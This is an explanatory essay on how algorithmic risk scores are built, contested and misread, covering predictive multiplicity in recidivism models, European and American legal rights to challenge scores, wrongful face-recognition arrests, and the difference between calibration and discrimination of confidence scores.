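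Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted a person as a recidivist only if he committed a new crime within five years and went back to prison for it. They then searched for simple points systems that performed within 1 per cent of the best one on the training data and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. They found 78 and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29 per cent of whom reoffended.

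The 78 models gave quite different weights to the same features, yet two chosen at random made the same prediction for 91 per cent of people. For nearly 70 per cent, all 78 predictions matched. The differences mostly concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have increased agreement, since they admitted only models that had small gaps between groups and in which a worse record could never lower a person's risk. Earlier studies of other data, including data from the American risk tool COMPAS, often found much more disagreement. The 78 models are only a sample of the possible ones, so another model might have made a different prediction for some of the people for whom all 78 made the same one.

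Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk policy for inmates about whom the models disagree. Each inmate gets the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns to him, so the system flags him only if every model does. They compare this policy with RisCanvi and with single points systems, whose results they averaged over ten training runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of recidivists and the share of non-recidivists whom a system classifies correctly.

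| People released in 2019 | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | Share of recidivists missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single points system | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Among the 1,881 people, the lowest-risk policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer than a single points system, but would miss about 77 more who reoffended. By the reasoning that links the harm of each kind of error to the threshold, the policy does less harm unless a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. Singh and Castillo accept that it would make the public less safe. They defend it because the consequences are punitive, and they appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Inmates usually cannot see how the system scores them, so they cannot argue that an equally good model would have given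 them a lower score. The policy would give them that lower score without an appeal.

Some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer people near the threshold, which a single model with a higher threshold would also do, rather than from settling disagreements fairly. The training data also made the models too pessimistic. The data included people released in 2015–2018 only if they had already reoffended, because the others could not yet count as non-recidivists, so about 55 per cent of the training cases were recidivists, compared with 29 per cent in the test data. Almost any step towards leniency would have helped correct this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the missing cases as one reason for the policy's success, and add that any system trained on recent releases would lack them too.

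The table also shows that multiplicity can do little for many people with a good case. The policy flags only people whom all 78 models flag, so its false positive rate means that 27.8 per cent of those who did not reoffend, about 370 people, were flagged by all 78 models. None of them could have pointed to a model in the set that had not flagged them.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) first distinguish the ways a decision can be wrong. They judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, and it has accepted some risk of error by choosing a threshold.

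Suppose it lends when the probability of repayment is above τ. Ideally it would decide by y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. It can't observe y, so the best it can do is to lend when

p(x) > τ,

where x stands for her true features and p(x) for the true probability of repayment given those features. But it doesn't know p or always have the right x. It actually lends when

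p̂(x̃) > τ,

where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is the data it holds about her. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it does not match y, and epistemically contestable if it does not match what p(x) warrants. Our applicant may have only the first kind of complaint. If she would in fact repay, but 70 per cent of people with her features would not, then refusing her was a mistake about her and still the right decision on the features the lender used.

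They add two weaker findings, which concern people similar to the applicant and not necessarily the applicant herself.

| What the person can show | What it means | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the actual fact, such as whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true features warrant | False data about her, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
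| "Somewhere" contestability | The decision about some similar person is wrong | Some explanations of the model, if they conflict with a sound intuition |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The estimate for some similar person is off, perhaps without changing any decision | Other explanations of the model, again with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard methods for explaining models reach only the bottom two rows, although many researchers have hoped that such methods would help people challenge decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision. Anchors finds conditions that are enough to produce the decision for nearly all similar people. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on data close to the person's, to estimate whether each feature raises or lowers her score.

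They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found a rejected applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. Had he asked for 1,382, the model would have accepted him. It is absurd that asking for more money should turn a bad risk into a good one, and he might well take this as proof that the lender should have accepted him. But it proves only that at least one of the two decisions is wrong. Perhaps the model should have refused him at 1,382 as well. (The model was a poor one. They deliberately let it overfit, and it was right only 68 per cent of the time on data in which 70 per cent of borrowers were good risks.)

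Their constructed example makes the same point with the true probabilities known. The threshold for a loan is a 50 per cent estimated chance of repaying, and the model doubles every true probability below 50 per cent. A person with a true chance of 20 per cent gets an estimate of 40 per cent, and the lender rightly refuses him. A very similar person with a true chance of 26 per cent gets an estimate of 52 per cent and receives a loan. The first person can complain of inconsistency, but the lender's mistake was approving the second. Most models make some errors, so an error in a similar case is little evidence that the decision being challenged was wrong.

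Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more, one of which is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender repeats its own development process 100 times with different reasonable choices, and 70 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. Her features can warrant only one of these decisions, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her. A model drawn at random from this process therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. That is a serious reason to review her case, though the refusal may still be correct. The calculation assumes that the lender has no reason to prefer the model it chose and that its data about her are accurate.

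She has a firmer case if the lender's data are wrong. The lender may have an old employment status on file, or a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. If she can prove the true facts, and the model would accept her with those facts, the lender can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model. Deanna Amato's employment records worked in much this way against Robodebt. To use this kind of evidence, a person has to know what data the lender holds and be able to find out what score the corrected data would produce. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people try a limited number of alternative inputs. They argue that European data protection law already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence.

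The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model didn't have. A student whose essay a detector flags for cheating can produce her drafts and the essay's version history. She doesn't have to dispute how the detector scored the features it had, because she can accept that most students with those features cheated and still show that she probably didn't. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that giving an ideal model more features never increases its expected number of wrong decisions, though it may get a particular case wrong that it previously got right.

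In Dawid's terms, the student has moved herself to a narrower reference class. The lender or school rarely has a model that includes the new fact, and it may have no record of similar cases to show how much the fact should count, so the two sides have to argue about its weight. Freiesleben and colleagues think this argument goes best when both sides want the same result, as when a bank would be glad to find another customer who will repay. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict. Some people will have no overruling evidence at all. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who has every sign of being a bad risk but would later win the lottery and repay the loan.

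### The gatecrasher

Even if the number and the facts behind it are correct, the applicant might object to its use. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the classic example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this man did not pay is 0.501.

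If that probability were enough, the organisers should win against the man and, since the evidence is the same, against each of the other 999 people. They could then collect 1,000 admission fees although 499 people had already paid. Cohen thought it plainly unjust for the man to lose on such evidence. The score is perfectly calibrated, there are no false data to correct, and no better model is available. People are troubled because none of the evidence concerns anything he did, apart from being there.

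Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence generalises, even evidence that seems to be about one person in particular. Suppose a witness testifies that she saw the man climb the fence. A court can rely on her testimony only because witnesses with reasonable eyesight, at that distance and in that light, are usually right. If such witnesses are right four times in five, the court is again drawing a conclusion about one case from the frequency in a group. On Schauer's view, the difference between testimony and statistics is one of degree, and a case based on a probability of 0.501 is weak because the probability is low, not because the evidence is statistical.

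But people tend to remain uneasy when the probability is higher. If only 10 of the 1,000 had paid, the probability that the man had not paid would be 0.99, well above what many witnesses can offer, yet it would still seem odd to order him to pay merely because he was in the crowd. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, 2012) attributes this unease to the head count's insensitivity to what the man did. If he had paid, the count would have been almost exactly the same, whereas the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence.

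This distinction helps to sort the features in a credit model. A record of missed payments would be different if the applicant had paid her bills, whereas her postcode would not. The lender must still generalise about her, however, because it is predicting a default that nobody can have witnessed yet. Even a loan officer who has known her for years has to reason from how people like her have behaved. Schauer's reply is therefore stronger against the applicant than against the spectator at the rodeo. But it does not excuse a lender for relying on a coarse generalisation when a better one is easily available. Cohen had to stipulate that there were no tickets or witnesses, but a lender that scores people by postcode can usually ask to see their bank statements.

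## What legal rights does a person have to challenge a score?

A lender that scores people by postcode could ask for their bank statements, but a refused applicant can't make it do so unless a law gives her that right. She might challenge the data behind her score, the method that turned the data into a score, the threshold, or the weight somebody gave the score, and the law treats these very differently. In the European Union, her most important rights exist only if somebody has made an automated decision about her, so that question comes first.

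### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human review, give their view, and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

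SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions because it calculated scores but did not lend money. It took this position in the case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she believed to be wrong.

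SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). If that was a calibrated chance of repaying, about six in seven people with her score would have repaid. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but refused to list the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. After the data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

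The Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The remaining issue was the effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score played "a determining role" in the bank's decision.

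The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank were the only decision-maker, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on the company that calculates the score. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores, not their calculation.

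The "draws strongly" test is harder to apply when a human makes the final decision. A loan officer who approves one low-scoring applicant in ten is probably still drawing strongly on the score, but the court did not specify whether that would hold if she approved three or four. Her approval rate also doesn't show whether she reads every file and usually agrees with the score, or hardly reads the files at all. An applicant can't discover this from her own refusal, because the evidence is in the bank's records about other people. The same doubt would arise over Amsterdam's Smart Check, where an employee looked at each flagged application before anyone investigated it.

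Verfassungsblog identifies a practical problem for credit agencies too. An agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how its customers will use a score, and the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. American credit agencies already have to disclose a person's credit score and the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how lenders use the score.

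### The data

A person has the best chance of reversing a decision when she can show that the data behind it are wrong, as Deanna Amato did with her employment records. European law is fairly strong on this point. Anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected, whether or not the company has made an automated decision.

It may still be hard to find out what a company used. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it gave her showed very good credit. The Court held that if the phone operator had received a different profile, CK was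 entitled to see it and to learn why the two differed.

Correcting an entry helps a refused applicant only if the model would have accepted her with the right data. The court suggested that a company might adequately explain a score by telling the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which could let her find out whether a correction would help. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such a statement proves little on its own. But if Dun & Bradstreet said that it would have accepted CK with a permanent job, and her contract proved that she had one, she could overturn the refusal.

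She may also have relevant facts that the model didn't use. Her right to give her own view lets her present them, and her right to human intervention means a person must receive them. Article 22 doesn't specify how much weight that person must give them, or what would be enough for her challenge to succeed.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people similar rights against credit bureaus and other "consumer reporting agencies", which must let them see and dispute the information on file. A pending case concerns whether the Act also covers scores for job applicants. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. Eightfold's software gives employers a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5 for each applicant. They allege that the company secretly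 assembled data such as social media profiles and location, without the disclosures and the chance to correct mistakes that the Act requires. They can win without showing that their scores were biased or wrong.

Eightfold told Reuters that it uses only information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media, according to Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. It also argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports the company by comparing it to a seller of database software, which does not become a credit bureau merely because its customers store personal data. The comparison is weaker if Eightfold itself gathers the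 data or produces the scores, and the two sides disagree about what it does.

Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to a federal one and asked the judge to dismiss it. The judge heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the beginning of September. If the plaintiffs win, applicants should be able to correct the data, but it is less certain that they would see the score. The Act's general right of access excludes risk scores and other predictors. However, an employer must give applicants a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them because of it, and the score might count as part of that report.

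### The method

Someone whose data are correct may still doubt how the score was calculated from them. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what CK needed to know, and he thought Dun & Bradstreet should give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He thought it should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information she could have recalculated her score and checked whether the company treated other people in the same way, but she could not have tested whether the scores were calibrated, because the list would not show who later paid their bills.

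The Court of Justice of the European Union instead required companies to explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A company can't satisfy this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not make sense of either. The court called this a genuine right to an explanation, but it mostly gives people a description of how they were scored. CK might learn that the model lowers the scores of people who move house often, but not whether it lowered hers by too much.

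If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases incompatible with the GDPR. An official can therefore examine a method the person never sees, but this helps her only if the official has the expertise to find a fault in it.

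Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, doubts that explanations of complex models can help people find or overturn unfair decisions. He considers methods such as LIME too unreliable because they only approximate what a model does. He would restrict fully automated decisions to models simple enough for people to follow. Explanations would then be accurate and would help people spot a wrong entry and work out its effect. But following every step of a simple points system would not help a loan applicant show that she would repay.

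Some laws let a person challenge the scoring method without proving her true risk. The German statute in the SCHUFA case allowed companies to use a score when deciding on a contract only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data were relevant. It also banned scores based only on address data. An applicant scored by postcode alone could therefore have objected that the score was unlawful, however well it predicted defaults.

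A criminal defendant can sometimes get much closer to the method. Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder and relied on DNA from a gun and a ski mask. The samples contained DNA from several people, so a company called Cybergenetics analysed them with its program TrueAllele. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if he did not. This is not the probability that he contributed, which also depends on the other evidence:

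odds that he contributed = likelihood ratio × odds before the DNA result.

Suppose the ratio is one million. If any of ten million people could equally well have left the DNA, the odds are about 10 to 1 that he did not leave it. If other evidence has already narrowed the possible sources to 100 people, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that he did.

Pickett could not have refuted such a ratio by proving some fact about himself. Even if he had worn the mask, the correct ratio might have been a thousand or a billion. His lawyers therefore asked for the program's source code, to check whether it carried out its statistical method correctly. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe a million dollars for any leak. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code and related documents,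 with a protective order to keep the company's secrets confidential. The court did not accept published tests of the program as a substitute for examination by the defence. In 2015 it emerged that coding errors in a rival program, STRmix, had affected 60 cases in Queensland.

The ruling gave Pickett a way to look for evidence that could overturn the number, before a judge decided whether the jury should hear it. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would require the party relying on the number to prove its reliability. Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafted the rule, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that existing rules let a court examine the reliability of an AI system when an expert witness relies on it. They do not clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button", for example on a face recognition program, and nobody can cross-examine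 the program. Under the latest draft, the party offering such evidence would have to give the other side notice and show, ordinarily through an expert, that the evidence rests on sufficient data and a reliable method. If it could not show this, the court would exclude the evidence, and the other side would not have to show what the right number was.

The rule is far from becoming law. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After mixed public comments, it revised the text in May 2026 but recommended no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would take more than three years to take effect. The committee has scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed, as LCJ's *Suggested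 Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes.

The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on experts cover complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That objection doesn't fully address Furman's example of the witness who only pressed the button. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Even if adopted, the rule would apply only to trials in federal courts. It would not help someone challenge a bank, an employer, or a risk score at sentencing, where the federal rules of evidence do not apply.

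### The threshold

OQ knew that she had scored 85.96 per cent, but not what score the bank required. SCHUFA may not have known either, because the bank sets its own threshold, so the SCHUFA ruling does not guarantee that she can learn the threshold from the agency. If the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, the bank owes her an explanation too. She might be able to infer the threshold if the bank tells her how different her data would have had to be for it to accept her application.

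Knowing the threshold would not give her grounds to have it changed, because the GDPR does not require a lender to accept any particular level of risk. Discrimination law gives people more grounds for a challenge. In some areas, such as employment in the United States, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Job applicants are using this approach in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case from 2023 that Epstein Becker Green also describes. They claim that Workday's software, which ranks and scores candidates for employers, discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants across the country to join the age claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that a practice's worse effect on older people is not enough for applicants to sue. The parties are now exchanging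 evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday may be able to withhold some bias tests it prepared at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how its tools performed.

A single applicant almost never gets such data. Because the data cover many people, they could show that a model or threshold excludes older applicants more often, much as the National Physical Laboratory's test revealed gaps between groups in face recognition. But they could not show that any particular plaintiff would have got the job. If the plaintiffs win, the court may order a change that helps later applicants, including some who would have been rejected under any reasonable threshold.

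### The weight given to the score

Eric Loomis tried to stop a judge from using a score at all. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check whether his sentence relied on accurate information, because the tool's maker kept secret how it weighted the factors.

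The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the COMPAS tool. He could therefore correct the data, but he still could not examine the method. The court also limited what judges may do with the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the factor that determines the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

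These limits are hard for a defendant to enforce. Loomis's judge referred to the high risk rating but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A defendant can rarely disprove such a claim. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand the tool well enough and had made this worse by refusing to let the company file a brief. The warnings describe the tool's weaknesses, but the judge decides how much they matter in each case.

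Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses under the Act include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. As Douglas notes, the GDPR's right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such condition, so a bank can't avoid it by having an official sign the refusal. The article doesn't include a right to contest the decision, but the explanation could help an applicant do so. If a bank admits that it nearly always follows the score, the applicant has evidence that the bank "draws strongly" on the score and can invoke the SCHUFA ruling.

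She may not be able to use Article 86 yet. Under the Act's original timetable, it applied from 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an amending law that has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For listed uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. An applicant could argue that she already has the right, while a bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

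### Why companies and agencies want limits

Providers spend money developing their models, and a competitor that saw the formula could copy it. This is a good reason not to publish a model, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a court. In both *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and *Pickett*, the judges found ways to examine a secret without making it public. If a company could refuse even that, nobody outside the company could check its method.

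People might also use an explanation to get a better score without becoming a better risk. An applicant who learns that the model would have accepted her with a slightly larger loan could ask for one. The danger is greater in fraud control, because someone planning a false claim could learn how to stay below the threshold. But the danger depends on which features the explanation reveals. An applicant can't change her age, and paying her bills on time would make her a better risk. Letting people correct false data about themselves also creates little danger, provided that they have to prove the correction.

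The cost of review is a stronger objection. The founder of Cybergenetics calculated that someone reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Experts would not read it that way, but even a short review costs far more than a €10 phone contract is worth. Cheaper duties are possible, and Colorado recently chose them. In May 2026 it repealed a law that would have required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments for systems used in important decisions. Its replacement, due to take effect in January 2027, concentrates on notice and disclosure, according to Epstein Becker Green. These duties cost companies less than impact assessments, but people mainly learn from them that a system was involved. One assessment can cover everyone a company scores, and it may reveal errors that no applicant could find from her own file.

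## How do operators read a confidence score?

People can challenge a score only after somebody has acted on it. Before that, an operator has to interpret it. Police use of face recognition shows several ways to misinterpret a score, and researchers have run experiments on how people respond when software displays its confidence.

### An "85 per cent match"

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. The sheriff's office ran camera footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer and his brother, who had also met the seller, each picked Richardson out of a photo line-up, and officers obtained a warrant.

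According to Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026), Richardson's lawyer produced time sheets showing that Richardson was at work in Charlotte when the seller handed over the car, but police and prosecutors were not satisfied. Prosecutors dropped the case more than a year after the sale. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

Reports differ on how long Richardson spent in jail. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, he counts 33 days in North Carolina and 50 in Jacksonville, 83 in all. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* also gives 33 days in North Carolina but 53 in Jacksonville, for a total of 86. The "more than 50 days" in some coverage seems to leave out North Carolina.

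Almost everyone involved misdescribed the 85 per cent similarity score. Richardson's wife recalls an officer saying it was the reason for the charge. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the sheriff's office calls the score "a probability rating" of how similar two photographs are. Atlanta Black Star wrote that a deputy had matched Richardson "with 85 percent accuracy". Even Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that accuses officers of trusting face recognition too much, calls the technology's output a "probability score".

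Richardson's 85 per cent was only a similarity score, so the chance that he was the seller also depended on how many people the software had searched through. In an invented example, the software gives the right man a score of at least 85 in nine searches out of ten, and gives one stranger in a million a score that high. If the database holds 100,000 people including the culprit, a search should produce, on average, 0.9 correct candidates and 0.1 wrong ones with scores of at least 85, so a candidate with such a score has a 90 per cent chance of being the culprit. With ten million people, it should produce 0.9 correct candidates and ten wrong ones, and the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If the culprit isn't in the database, the chance is zero.

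The same sheriff's office identified Robert Dillon as a match in a child-luring case with a higher score, 93 per cent, but he lived about 300 miles from the scene and prosecutors dropped his case too. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports another wrongful arrest by the office, of a 38-year-old man. We can't tell from these cases how often an 85 or 93 per cent match is wrong, because we don't know how many such matches were right.

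The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided Richardson's case. It points out that the software only produced a possible suspect, and that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller before they identified Richardson. Two witnesses would normally be strong support, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing over Dillon's arrest, argues that a false match makes the line-up that follows unreliable. If the software picks an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, and the police then choose photographs of other people who resemble him, he may look more like the culprit than anyone else in the set.

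In an invented example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen innocent one 10 per cent of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40 per cent of the time, the multiplier falls to 1.5. Two witnesses who choose independently would multiply the odds by 36 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. An officer who reads the 85 per cent as a probability and then adds two identifications to it therefore counts the same resemblance three times.

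### Wrong alerts per scan and per alert

Operators can also misread a correct error rate. In 2026 Western Australia Police tested live face recognition to find people on a watch list. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, reports that the cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police published an incorrect-alert rate of 0.0009 per cent, which is eight divided by the 905,000 faces scanned, not by the 209 alerts.

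That figure is useful to someone who is not on the list and wants to know her risk of being flagged, which is about 1 in 113,000 per scan. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the chance that it is wrong. That is the number of false alerts divided by all 209 alerts, which gives 3.8 per cent, or about 1 in 26. If he used the published rate instead, he would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 4,000.

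The two rates can also rank police forces differently, or show very different gaps between them. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were 0.0003 per cent of scans and 0.5 per cent of alerts. Western Australia's error rate was three times London's by the first measure and eight times by the second. The figures imply that London's cameras produced a true alert about once in every 1,600 scans, compared with once in every 4,500 in Western Australia. Because base rates differ, an officer can't assume that a rate from one place applies in another.

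Public figures sometimes don't include enough information to calculate what share of alerts are wrong. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* mentions that Essex Police recorded one false match in 383,000 scans. That one error would be 10% of alerts if the scans produced ten, but 0.2% if they produced 500. Reason cites the ACLU's count of at least 15 Americans wrongly arrested since 2019 after false matches, but the rate of wrongful arrests can't be calculated from that count without the number of searches or correct arrests.

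The 3.8 per cent also includes only the alerts that police recognised as identifying the wrong person. A correct alert means that the person is the one on the list. In a live search for someone named in a warrant, this may be most of what the officer needs to know. When police search for an unknown suspect, as in Richardson's case, they still have to show that the person they found was involved in the crime.

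### When officers take a lead for evidence

A facial recognition match that is probably wrong can still be a useful lead, because an investigator can check it against other facts. It becomes dangerous when the investigator treats it as already checked. British police are supposed to treat candidate matches from the Police National Database as intelligence, which may suggest whom to investigate but doesn't prove who was in the picture.

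Some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential facial recognition match, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a November 2026 press release from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits, but Biometric Update notes that the less experienced ones are more likely to request searches. Existing guidance and training are mostly for the people who operate the database, not for the investigators who receive the results.

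Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology and taken inappropriate action. This is somewhat reassuring, but police records are a poor basis for counting such cases. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures, also reported by LBC, 22 forces sent in either no return or an incomplete one on their required audits of searches, and another seven had not appointed an auditor.

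The Home Office published a survey of database users at the same time. About a third of respondents wrongly believed that a face recognition match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Because they have access to the system, one might expect them to know more about it than the average investigator.

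The survey had 779 respondents, 13 per cent of the roughly 6,000 people eligible. About a third of respondents, or 260 people, were wrong or unsure about the rule. Among all eligible users, the share could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if everyone who didn't respond knew the rule, to 91 per cent, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. That third also includes both people who were wrong and people who were unsure, and the two groups may behave quite differently. An officer who is unsure about the rule might look it up or ask a colleague, while one who is sure that a match counts as evidence has no reason to.

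### Calibration and sensitivity

If police software displayed a calibrated probability instead of a similarity score, an officer could no longer mistake similarity for the probability of a correct match. But she might still be unable to tell which results to trust. A system that answers 100 questions, gets 66 right and attaches "66 per cent" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Another system also gets 66 right, but attaches "90 per cent" to the right answers and "80 per cent" to the wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a reader who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

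Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for this capacity to separate right answers from wrong ones. The term comes from psychology, where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, but for software it describes only a statistical pattern. They measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability, called the AUC, is 0.5 for the first system, counting ties as half, and 1 for the second.

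They also give a formula. They convert the confidence scores to log-odds and assume that these follow two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. Then

d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ and AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two means are one standard deviation apart, d is 1 and the AUC is about 0.76.

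Poor calibration is often easier for developers to repair than poor sensitivity. They can compare past scores with outcomes and rescale the scores to match. But if rescaling turns every 90 into a 75 and every 80 into a 60, the answers stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. To improve sensitivity, developers usually have to change the model or its training.

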